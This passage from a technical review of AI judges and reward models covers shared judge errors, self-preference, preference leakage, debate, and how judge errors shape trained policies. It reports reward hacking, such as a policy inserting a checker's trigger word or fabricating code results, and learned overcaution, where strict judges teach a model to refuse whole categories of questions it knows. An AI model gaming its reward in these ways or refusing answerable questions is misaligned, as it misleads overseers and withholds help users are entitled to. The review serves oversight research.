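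Choosing judges from different companies helps only a little. Two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 points more often on Helm and 7 points more often on the Hugging Face leaderboard, with other measured factors held constant. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed on their errors about 13 points more often. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer picked the same option on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them.

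Shared errors can lead a judge to accept wrong answers. Suppose a judge marks a policy's answers by comparing them with its own, and is wrong on half of the questions that the policy misses. If the two pick the same wrong option on 60% of the questions they both miss, the judge accepts 30% of the policy's wrong answers. When Kim and colleagues tested judges that mark this way, each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially models from its own company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions that it had missed.

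Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that adjusts for accuracy, since two good models will often agree simply because both are right. Their measure is

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models give the same answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the probability that two independent models with the same accuracies would. For two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2/3$, or about 0.65. If they agree 80% of the time, $\kappa_p$ is about 0.42.

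Nine judges then graded free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5 7B had scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B had scored 51%. Across all the models, the correlation between similarity to the judge and the judge's score averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble good judges and also should get high scores. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 and statistically significant for every judge.

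Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more capable models made more similar mistakes. These models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the trend may have changed since. Errors in the answer key could explain part of the trend. When the key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right option, and both measures count this as a shared mistake. As models improve, such cases make up more of their recorded errors.

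### Favoring its own answers

A policy used as the judge may favor its own answers, a bias called self-preference. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), Panickssery and others (2024) showed that leading models could recognize their own outputs and favored them, and that models that were better at recognizing their outputs had a stronger bias. But *UDA* (2025) compared judges' ratings of their own Arena-Hard answers with other judges' ratings and found differences from −38% to +90%, so some judges underrate their own answers.

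A judge may also favor its own answer because the answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, factual and coding questions with checkable answers to separate the two cases. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, in both orders and without model names. In mathematics comparisons where exactly one answer was right, Qwen2.5 72B was correct 96.6% of the times it preferred its own answer. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still preferred it 86% of the time.

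These figures are compatible because the model usually had the better answer. If its answer is right in 96 of 100 such pairs, a judge that always picks its own answer will be right 96% of the time but miss all of its own errors, which an audit is meant to find. Stronger models made fewer errors, but when they were wrong, they tended to pick their own answer more often. Writing out long reasoning before the verdict reduced the problem.

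A judge can prefer its own wrong answers on these questions without recognizing its own style, because it may make the same mistake when judging as it did when answering. In that case, a different model that makes the same mistake will also prefer the wrong answer, so switching to that model won't fix the problem.

### Favoring a model trained on related data

A judge can also favor a different model because that model learned from the judge's outputs, or from those of a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this preference leakage, in a paper titled *Preference Leakage*. They distinguish three relationships between the judge and the model that generates the training data: the two can be the same model, one can descend from the other, or both can belong to the same family.

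Li and colleagues' main experiment covers the first relationship. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained three copies of a small base model, the students, each on a different model's answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

If $\text{WR}(i,j)$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, the leakage score is

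$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\text{WR}(i,i) - \text{AVG}(i,j)}{\text{AVG}(i,j)} + \frac{\text{WR}(j,j) - \text{AVG}(j,i)}{\text{AVG}(j,i)}\right]$$

where $\text{AVG}(i,j)$ is the average of $\text{WR}(i,i)$ and $\text{WR}(i,j)$. Suppose each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40%. The average is 50%, so each judge favors its student by 20% and the score is 20%. The table gives the average over the two benchmarks.

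| The two judges, each with its own student | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

For two evenly matched students, a score of 27.9% means each wins about 64% of the time when its own teacher is the judge and 36% when the other judge decides. The effect grew with the share of the student's training data that came from the judge, and was largest in the smallest students.

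GPT-4o and Llama could still be biased despite their near-zero scores. The score measures how much two judges differ, so it will be close to zero if both favor the same style. GPT-4o and Llama come from different developers, but they may have similar preferences, in which case using one to check the other would miss the bias.

### What nine votes are worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth about

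$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only about 2.6. SNLI is a similar test, and AlphaNLI asks which of two explanations fits a story better.

| Test | Effective votes | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Prediction for nine independent judges |
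|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined judges from two different developers, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each developer lowered the panel's value to 1.93 votes. Step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or estimating each judge's typical errors, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's result and the result predicted for independent judges.

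Shared errors also made the judges' unanimous verdicts less reliable. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, since the correct label is whatever most of 100 people chose and many of the items are ambiguous. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

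### The "over 85%" finding

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026), a paper on safety judges, cites the finding that lightweight language model judges repeat over 85% of the most confident errors made by classifiers, a different kind of system. The finding comes from Rao and Callison-Burch's tests of two classifiers, Jev and the Decider. If the judges' errors had been independent of the classifiers' errors, the judges would have repeated only about half. For each classifier, the tests used three low-priced judges and 84 errors, the 12 most confident from each of seven sets of graded items.

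The baseline of about half is a stricter comparison than random guessing. For each error, Rao and Callison-Burch counted how often the same judge gave that wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and the same human label. The baseline therefore already accounts for a shared tendency to grade harshly.

The finding did not hold on every test. On a set of learner essays, the judges repeated the Decider's errors no more often than the baseline predicts. On health conversations, they repeated 44.4% of its confident errors, compared with an expected 24.8%. Higher-priced models from the same three vendors repeated 94.8% of Jev's errors but 79.8% of the Decider's. Human raters had disagreed on 62 of the 72 Jev errors that had several ratings, so many of these may be disputed cases rather than clear errors. One of the judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, is also closely related to a model that labeled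 some of the Decider's training data.

Lee and colleagues found a similar overlap among safety classifiers. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that people had labeled harmful. Llama-Guard-3, an open classifier, missed 15 of those 30, but would have missed only about 3 if its errors were independent of Jev's. In a separate human audit, none of the language model judges, which included frontier models, caught more than one of 10 harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate, since a judge that catches 30% of such responses would still catch at most one of 10 about 15% of the time.

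### Averaging leaves the shared part of the error

Judges that output scores can be averaged instead of counted as votes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze what averaging removes. In the simplest version, judge $j$ makes an error $e_j = c + u_j$ on an answer, where $c$ is the part that all the judges share and $u_j$ is particular to that judge. With $J$ judges, the variance of the average error and the expected disagreement between judges are

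$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

If the error shared by all judges and each judge's independent error both have a variance of 0.5, one judge's total error has a variance of 1. Averaging four judges lowers it to 0.625, and no number of judges can bring it below 0.5.

The second formula shows why disagreement is a poor warning sign. If the shared part has a variance of 0.9 and the individual part 0.1, four judges disagree much less (0.075 instead of 0.375), but their average error has a higher variance (0.925). No other statistic calculated from the judges' scores alone can reveal the shared part either. If every judge gives an answer two extra points, the scores look the same as if the answer were two points better.

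The shared error matters more when a developer selects the best of many answers. If large errors are rare enough, and leaving aside errors that affect every answer to a prompt equally, the expected gap between the selected answer's combined score and its true quality is at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$. Here $K$ is the number of answers and $v$ is a variance bound on the ensemble's error, equal to its variance if the errors are Gaussian. The gap in any single selection can be larger. With $K = 32$, the bound is 2.63 for the single judge above, 2.08 for the four judges, and 1.32 for four judges with independent errors.

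In a test on GSM8K problems, Afrin and Shihab had five judges select from 32 answers written by a very small model. Averaging the five judges' scores selected a correct answer 2.8 points more often than a typical single judge did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and reduced the overstatement. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did not reliably improve on a plain average. The average selected a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, although at least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37%.

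Afrin and Shihab summarize earlier work on reward models that reached similar conclusions. Coste and others (2024) found that ensembles of reward models reduce overoptimization. Eisenstein and others (2023) confirmed this but also found that a policy could still exploit faults that every member shared. Ensembles worked better when their members differed before reward-model fine-tuning than when the differences arose only during it.

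### When a noisy reference looks like a shared error

Measuring judges' errors requires knowing the true quality of each answer. Auditors often use a single stronger judge's score as the reference instead. Afrin and Shihab show that this biases the estimate of how much error the judges share, because any error in the reference shifts every judge's measured error by the same amount. Suppose the judges' real errors are independent with a variance of 1, and the reference has an independent error with a variance of 0.5. Each measured error then has a variance of 1.5, and each pair of measured errors has a covariance of 0.5. The judges' errors therefore appear to have a correlation of 0.33 when the true correlation is zero.

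If the reference instead makes the same mistakes as the judges, subtracting its score hides those mistakes and makes the estimate too low. A developer who doesn't know which case applies can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

Two references with independent errors solve the first problem. The auditor measures one judge's error against the first reference and another judge's against the second, then calculates the covariance between the two. The references' errors cancel out on average. Their independence is most believable if the references work in different ways, such as a program that checks answers and a language model. The scores of two learned references from different model families had a correlation of 0.42 on GsM8K and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so on the open-ended prompts they tended to disagree about which answers were better.

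Wrong benchmark labels can also create a false correlation between judges' errors. Suppose two judges are each right on 95% of pairs, their errors are independent, and 3% of the labels are wrong. Both judges usually pick the better answer on the mislabeled pairs and are marked wrong, which gives their measured errors a correlation of 0.33. This makes Kohli's correlation of 0.44 on RewardBench hard to interpret, since the item-response audit flagged 10% and 13% of the items in that benchmark's two chat sections. Label errors are a much weaker objection to Zhou's results, which are based on known answers to school mathematics problems.

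### What an opposing model can add

Debate can help even when every judge would make the same mistake unaided, because it gives the judge an argument to check, while a vote only adds another verdict. In Wang's experiments, a judge accepted an answer that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. If an opponent points to that sum, the judge only has to redo the addition. Debate won't help if the opponent also misses the error, or if the judge can't tell which side is right.

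Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had weaker models judge debates between stronger ones. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. They were also more accurate with debate than alone when the debaters could read a passage that the judges couldn't see. The debaters could supply information from the passage, but an additional judge that hadn't seen it couldn't. On tasks without this difference in information, such as mathematics and coding, debate had mixed results compared with judges answering alone.

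The 2026 debate-training experiment with Gemini models found a benefit in mathematics too. The policy, critic and judge all came from one model family, so the benefit can't have come from mixing developers' models. Training the critic alongside the policy seems to have mattered more.

Debate also depends on whether the judge can follow the argument. Engels and colleagues estimated that a judge facing a much more capable debater did barely better than chance. None of these experiments tested whether an opponent from another developer finds more of the shared errors than a copy of the policy does.

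### When a mixed panel is worth using

Verga and others (2024) reported that panels of small models from different families did better than a single large judge. Kohli sees no conflict with the nine-judge results, because that work compared panels with a typical judge, whereas Kohli compared them with the best one. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged 67.5% on their own and the majority scored 72.0%. Identifying the best judge requires correct labels, so a developer who has none may reasonably prefer a panel to an arbitrary choice. Five judges provided about 90% of the effective votes that nine did. (Yue and Vance tested a vote of five judges; see "Which of a judge's errors does the trained model inherit?")

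Disagreements within a panel can also help people choose which items to review. When at least one of Kohli's judges disagreed, the majority was right on 63.1% of the items, compared with 90.9% when all nine agreed. Reviewing the disputed items would therefore uncover more errors per check than reviewing a random sample. People also need to review some of the unanimous items to find errors that all the judges share.

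Differences between models can also be useful in training. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 model pairs and 15 language tasks. The strong model gained more when its mistakes were less like the weaker model's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy. The weaker model's labels evidently contained some information the stronger one lacked.

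Such differences help in judging too, which is how Xu and colleagues' router could beat both of its models on ordinary chat pairs.

A developer choosing a second judge should therefore measure how often both judges make the same error on answers with known labels, as well as each judge's accuracy. Suppose the first judge accepts 30% of wrong answers. Candidate A accepts only 20%, but its errors have a correlation of 0.6 with the first judge's. Candidate B accepts 30%, and its errors are independent of the first judge's. With A, both judges would accept about 17% of wrong answers. With B, both would accept 9%, even though B is less accurate than A on its own.

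## Which of a judge's errors does the trained model inherit?

Developers can't predict how a judge's errors will affect the policy from the error rate alone. Some wrong verdicts hardly affect training, but a dozen consistent ones can change how the policy handles a whole category of questions.

### Random errors and consistent ones

Suppose a judge accepts wrong answers at a rate $\rho^+$ and rejects right ones at a rate $\rho^-$, whatever the answers say. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give the average reward as

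$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

where $r^*$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\rho^+ = 0.2$ and $\rho^- = 0.3$, right answers earn 0.7 on average and wrong ones 0.2. The gap is half what it should be, but training still favors right answers. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.0% on a mathematics test even though the rewards for 40% of its training questions were reversed. With correct rewards it reached 75.9%. Other models tolerate less, and Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% of the questions reversed.

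Consistent errors are different because the policy can learn to trigger or avoid them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on decimal arithmetic with a checker that was perfect except for one deliberate flaw. In two of the tests, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. In one, the policy only added a polite opening containing the word to otherwise sound working, and accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect checker. In the other, the word led the policy to write program code it couldn't run and make up the result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

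The number of errors the judge made didn't determine how much it harmed training. Training could collapse when the judge accepted near misses on just one side of the correct number, but it only stalled when the judge accepted them on both sides, even though that meant strictly more errors.

Consistent rejections of right answers mostly just delayed training. When the checker rejected a common answer format, the policy switched to another and kept learning. But a policy can't avoid rejections by changing format if they depend on the question.

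### Training a model to answer or abstain

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied such rejections in 814 training runs. They trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if it was rejected, while "I don't know" scored 0.5. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the grader accepts the answer more than half the time.

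Each run trained for 120 steps, using GRPO with a KL penalty, on 750 questions from one of three public datasets. The test used about 750 other questions. The graders included the answer key, five open reference-free judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, and a judge that saw the correct answer. Yue and Vance also built artificial graders whose errors they placed by hand.

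The reference-free judges output a probability that the answer is correct. With a cut-off of 0.5, the Qwen3.5 9B judge accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong. The policies trained with it learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the cut-offs until each judge accepted 50% or 35% of the answers. In some runs they used a matched cut-off, at which the judge accepted as many answers as were correct according to the answer key.

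At the strictest setting, the Qwen3.5 judge rejected any answer it rated below about 0.98, so many of its false rejections were answers it rated as very probably right. For example, it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic after giving it a 0.96 probability of being correct.

### Rewarded mistakes stay with their question

When a judge accepted a wrong answer, the policy mostly memorized that answer for that question. Judges accepted their own policies' wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on training questions, but only 3 points more often on new questions.

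The result was even clearer with an artificial grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, chosen in advance with no pattern a model could learn. After policies were trained against it, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of their wrong answers on the training questions, but only 35% to 36% on new questions, the rate expected by chance.

Training with a lenient judge still leads to more wrong answers, because the policy never learns to abstain. Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions after training with the lenient Qwen3.5 judge, compared with 11 after training with the answer key.

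Correct verdicts on single answers didn't carry over much either. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with a simple rule in which the untrained model writes 32 answers to each question and abstains where they agree least, with the number of abstentions matched to the trained policy's. On a scale from 0 to 100, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 above it, and those trained with the judge that saw the correct answer scored 1.0 above, but both intervals include zero. Tracking each question separately, they estimate that a grader's knowledge corrects about one answer in a hundred on new questions.

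The form of an answer did carry over. When a grader usually accepted long wrong answers, the policy gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. This fits the judge-hacking experiments, in which policies learned ways of writing that worked across many problems (see "What happens when a model is trained to satisfy an AI judge?"). Closed-book answers of a few words leave less room for this.

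### Twelve verdicts and a lost category

Yue and Vance noticed that the judges often rejected correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia or the Ottoman Empire. They wrote questions about 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of them used in training. Before training, Llama correctly answered 187 of the questions about former states and all 65 about present-day ones.

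After training with the strictest Qwen3.5 judge, Llama refused questions about 98% of the former-state capitals it had known and 1% of the present-day ones. Only 17 of the 750 training questions asked about former-state capitals. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers.

The table shows how the loss grew as the judge became stricter. The second column covers ordinary test questions from PopQA, the dataset used in these runs. A right answer scores 100 and an abstention scores 50.

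| Grader used to train Llama | Abstains on new questions | Refuses known former-state capitals | Score on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 10% | 2% | 83.7 |
| Qwen3.5 judge, cut-off of 0.5 | 1% | 0% | 81.7 |
| Qwen3.5 judge, matched to the answer key | 26% | 42% | 81.0 |
| Qwen3.5 judge, accepts 50% | 48% | 88% | 74.3 |
| Qwen3.5 judge, accepts 35% | 61% | 98% | 69.0 |

Strictness explains some of the loss at the bottom of the table. When Yue and Vance used the answer key but rejected right answers at random until Llama abstained equally often, Llama refused about half of the questions on former-state capitals. The matched cut-off is more worrying because a developer could reasonably choose it. It lowers the score only slightly, and random rejections of the same strictness made Llama refuse only about 5% of the category. However, refusal rates at the matched cut-off ranged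 from 10% to 68% across five runs.

To test whether the twelve verdicts caused the loss, Yue and Vance copied the judge's rejections at the matched cut-off into a fixed grader. They then made one version that accepted all twelve answers and one that rejected them all, and trained Llama three times with each:

| | Twelve answers accepted | Twelve answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right training answers rejected overall | 186 of 646 (28.8%) | 198 of 646 (30.7%) |
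| Known former-state capitals refused | 5% | 90% |
| Known present-day capitals refused | 0% | 2% |

Raising the false-rejection rate by two points thus raised refusals in the category by 85 points. Refusal rates in the individual runs were 0%, 1% and 13% when the grader accepted the answers, and 79%, 93% and 100% when it rejected them. In a similar test with a much stricter grader, rejecting four of the twelve answers raised Llama's refusals from 31% to 85%. The Qwen policy's refusals rose more slowly, from 15% with no rejections to 41% with four and 81% with eight.

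The way GRPO calculates advantages helps explain why these rejections did more than slow learning. Suppose seven of eight sampled replies to a question say "Rome" and one says "I don't know". If the grader rejects "Rome", the rewards are seven zeros and one 0.5. The advantage is about 2.65 for "I don't know" and −0.38 for each "Rome", so training pushes the policy to abstain. If all eight replies had said "Rome", every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from that question.

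Llama also treated former and present-day states more differently than its judges did. At the strictest setting, it refused 62% to 95% of the questions about former states' capitals on which its own judge would have accepted its answers. It kept answering most questions about present-day capitals, even those on which the judge would have rejected its answers. The OLMo 2 judge rejected 84% of Llama's right answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones, while Llama refused 89% and 5% of the questions, respectively.

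A simple rule based on the expected reward doesn't fully explain which of a judge's errors the trained model inherits. Yue and Vance tested such a rule with no fitted constants, and it failed to predict the differences between judges.

### The answers were still there

Yue and Vance then prevented the trained models from writing "I don't know" or similar refusals. Llama trained with the strictest Qwen3.5 judge gave the right capital for 94% of the former states it had previously refused to answer about. Training had changed whether it answered but left most of its knowledge in place.

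False rejections can also do more lasting damage. On NQ-open, another of the datasets, the answer key itself was so narrow that it rejected 37% to 39% of the answers that a separate audit counted as right. These rejections were spread across all kinds of questions, and in four of six runs the Qwen policy learned to answer "I don't know" to everything. When forced to answer, those four policies were right on 4% of new questions, compared with 26% for the untrained model.

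### Why accuracy and abstention rates hid the loss

The ordinary PopQA test set contained only 11 capitals of former states that Llama knew. Refusing to answer all 11 questions adds about 1.5 points to the abstention rate over 750 questions. In the experiment with twelve hand-set verdicts, abstention was between 6% and 8% with either grader, and the score differed by 2.7 points between the two.

Strict judges also moved refusals from one category to another. Policies trained with them withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, almost the same as the 26.6 for policies that were trained with random rejections and abstained equally often. A developer watching the two totals would have seen nothing unusual about the judge.

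A majority vote of five judges didn't help when Yue and Vance set it to accept only 35% of answers. It rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, depending on the policy, and the Qwen policy refused 85% of the category and the Llama policy 95%. As a classifier, the vote separated right answers from wrong ones better than its individual members did, but the judges tended to reject the same right answers (see "Do more judges, other developers' models or debate remove shared errors?"). A looser vote rejected only two to four of the twelve, but Yue and Vance didn't train with it.

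Besides former states, the errors affected questions asking which country a place is in. Judges often rejected right answers to these, so Yue and Vance tested the policies on 2,569 new questions. Policies trained with strict judges refused 83% of the country questions that Llama had answered correctly in at least 31 of 32 attempts. Policies trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%.

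### Using the model's own majority answer

If a grader's knowledge hardly affects how the trained model answers new questions, a grader with no knowledge might work as well. Yue and Vance built such a grader by having the untrained model answer each training question 32 times. If at least 20 answers agreed, they used that answer as the key. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know".

Across six combinations of policy and dataset, this reward scored an average of 0.2 points below the answer key (95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above). The policies refused only 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they had known. Training with better graders still raised scores over the majority reward, by 2.0 points with Sonnet and by 3.1 points with the judge that saw the correct answer.

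The majority reward fails when the model is confidently wrong. On TriviaQA, Qwen's answers reached 50% accuracy only when about 29 of 32 agreed. Requiring only 20 to agree therefore rewarded many wrong answers, and the resulting policy scored 3.4 points below the one trained with the answer key. Raising the threshold to 27 closed the gap, but finding the right threshold requires a sample of questions with known answers.

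The majority answers came from the untrained model and stayed fixed, which may have affected the result. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the majority answers came from the policy as it trained. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

### How far the closed-book results reach

Both lost categories come from one dataset, the policies are small, and each setting has only two to six runs. The KL penalty also kept the policies close to the untrained models. Without it, 22% to 94% of their answers to new questions changed, so the finding that knowledge survives applies only to training with the penalty.

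Yue and Vance tried to extend the test to open-ended requests that a model could refuse. Two judges scored answers to 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests, but the judges' rejections of harmless answers didn't concentrate in particular categories. There was no pattern for a policy to inherit, so the task couldn't test the effect, and they trained no policies on it.

They also checked whether false rejections spread more than false acceptances because they are easier to predict from the question, and found no clear difference. Whether an error spreads seems to depend on whether it follows a visible feature of the question or the answer. A judge that consistently accepts wrong answers in one category could therefore teach the policy to answer in that category when it should abstain.

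### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

The theory of Shang and colleagues deals with competing answers to a single prompt. In its simplest case, where training on one answer doesn't directly affect the others, the policy's internal score for answer $y$ changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big[r(y) - V\big]$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's probability and $V$ is the policy's average reward. A common answer that is slightly better than average can therefore grow faster than a rare answer that is much better.

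Suppose a policy writes the best answer (reward 1) 1% of the time, a mediocre one (reward 0.8) 30% of the time, and many bad ones (reward −1) the remaining 69%. The average reward is −0.44. The best answer's score grows at $0.01 \times 1.44 = 0.0144$, and the mediocre answer's at $0.30 \times 1.24 = 0.372$, about 26 times as fast. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the best answer at first becomes rarer, and the policy can get stuck on the mediocre one.

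A helpful error can prevent this. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average reward falls to −0.98. The best answer's score then grows at a rate of 0.0198 while the mediocre answer's score slowly falls, so the policy moves toward the best answer from the start.

Giving one rare bad answer −0.6 instead of −1 would be harmless, because −0.6 is still below the original average. But if the judge gave 0.8 to a bad answer that the policy writes 30% of the time, the policy would get stuck on that answer for the same reason that it got stuck on the mediocre one, even though the best answer still has the highest reward.

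Whether a judge's error helps depends on how similar the answers are. If the mediocre and best answers have much in common, learning the mediocre one can also make the best one more likely, so the model may not get stuck on the mediocre answer even without the error.

Shang and colleagues saw a similar problem when they trained Qwen3 1.7B to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only for satisfying both could teach it both. But partial rewards sometimes worked better, so the starting probabilities of satisfying each constraint don't alone determine which reward to use.

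### Does harm-aware accuracy predict training?

Ordinary pairwise accuracy counts every wrong ranking as equally bad. Shang and colleagues' harm-aware accuracy forgives a wrong ranking if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average, $\bar V(x)$. For pairs of a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, it is

$$\text{HAcc} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(x,y_c,y_r) \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}\Big[r(x,y_r) < \max\big\{r(x,y_c),\, \bar V(x)\big\}\Big]$$

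Suppose the better answer scores 0.4, the worse one 0.7, and the policy's average is 1.0. This is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy, because training will make both answers less likely. If the worse answer scored 1.3, it would be an error under both measures.

In Shang and colleagues' tests with 13 reward models, harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain from training better than ordinary accuracy did, and it usually led to a better choice of reward model. But its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to answers the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the gain much less well than accuracy on the prompts used in training.

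Harm-aware accuracy would also miss the kind of error that made Llama stop giving the right capitals for former states. If a judge gives both a right and a wrong capital 0, and some replies of "I don't know" earn 0.5, the average is above zero. The measure then counts the pair as correct, although training is pushing the policy away from the right answer. Shang and colleagues' theory allows that scoring the best answer below average can do harm, but the measure can't detect this case without knowing which answer is best. The theory also covers only a single prompt, so it doesn't address how an error spreads from twelve questions to hundreds of others.

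### What an audit should report

An audit should report false acceptances and false rejections separately for each category, alongside the overall error rate. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both on the policy's own answers, at the start and end of training. Which error is more common depends on the type of checker. On one mathematics test they cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Their evidence is narrow because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model and most tasks were mathematical.

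*SLMJury* (2026) reports part of this breakdown for three small judges. About 60% to 65% of their errors were false acceptances, and the false rejections clustered in competition mathematics and general reasoning. Converting these shares into error rates requires the number of right and wrong answers judged. For example, if a policy gives 800 right and 200 wrong answers and a judge makes 100 errors, 62 of them false acceptances, the judge accepts 31% of the wrong answers and rejects about 5% of the right ones.

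A random sample of verdicts is usually too small to cover rare categories. In Yue and Vance's training data, 300 random questions would include about seven on former-state capitals. A better method is to draw a minimum number from each category, then weight the results to estimate the overall rate.

Yue and Vance also suggest a check that needs few or no labels. Before training, the developer collects the answers that the untrained policy gives almost every time and counts how many the judge rejects in each category. On PopQA, about nine in ten of these answers were right. At the strictest cut-off, the judges rejected 75% of the answers about former states, compared with 46% (Llama) and 39% (Qwen) of all the collected answers.

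For Llama, categories with higher counts tended to have more refusals later at the strictest cut-off, with a rank correlation of 0.65. At the matched cut-off, where there were few refusals to rank, the correlation was only 0.14.

The choice of categories can also hide a problem. Capital questions as a whole had the lowest rejection rate in training, 18%, because most asked about familiar countries. The fresh questions covered more former states and little-known places, and on these the capital category showed the largest excess of refusals over random rejections. A developer should therefore read some of the rejected answers before settling on categories, and count the policy's refusals in each category again after training.

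## How can an audit correct the reward during training?

If an auditor's verdicts feed into the reward, they can keep an update from reinforcing a bad answer. Xu and colleagues' router does this for pairs on which the reward model is uncertain, but it doesn't correct errors the reward model makes confidently. Three designs from 2026 try to detect answers that score higher than they should. One uses a classifier that reads the reward model's activations, another uses a stricter test suite, and the third uses a critic whose objections an external tool has to confirm.

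### Scaling the reward by an auditor's confidence

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train an auditor by giving it an opponent. The opponent, which they call the Hacker, is a language model that searches for answers the reward model overrates. If $A(x,y)$ is the auditor's estimate of the probability that an answer is genuine, the Hacker's reward is

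$$R(x,y) + \lambda \log A(x,y)$$

with the usual KL penalty on top. At their setting of $\lambda = 0.5$, an answer that the auditor considers 90% likely to be genuine loses 0.05 points, and one it considers 10% likely loses 1.15. The Hacker therefore looks for answers that get past both the reward model and the auditor, while the auditor keeps learning from the Hacker's latest attempts and from older ones that had fooled it.

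The auditor is a small neural network that takes the reward model's activations as input instead of the text. These activations are the 4,096 numbers in the layer just before the score, which the reward model then reduces to one. The hope is that they still show whether an answer deserved its score.

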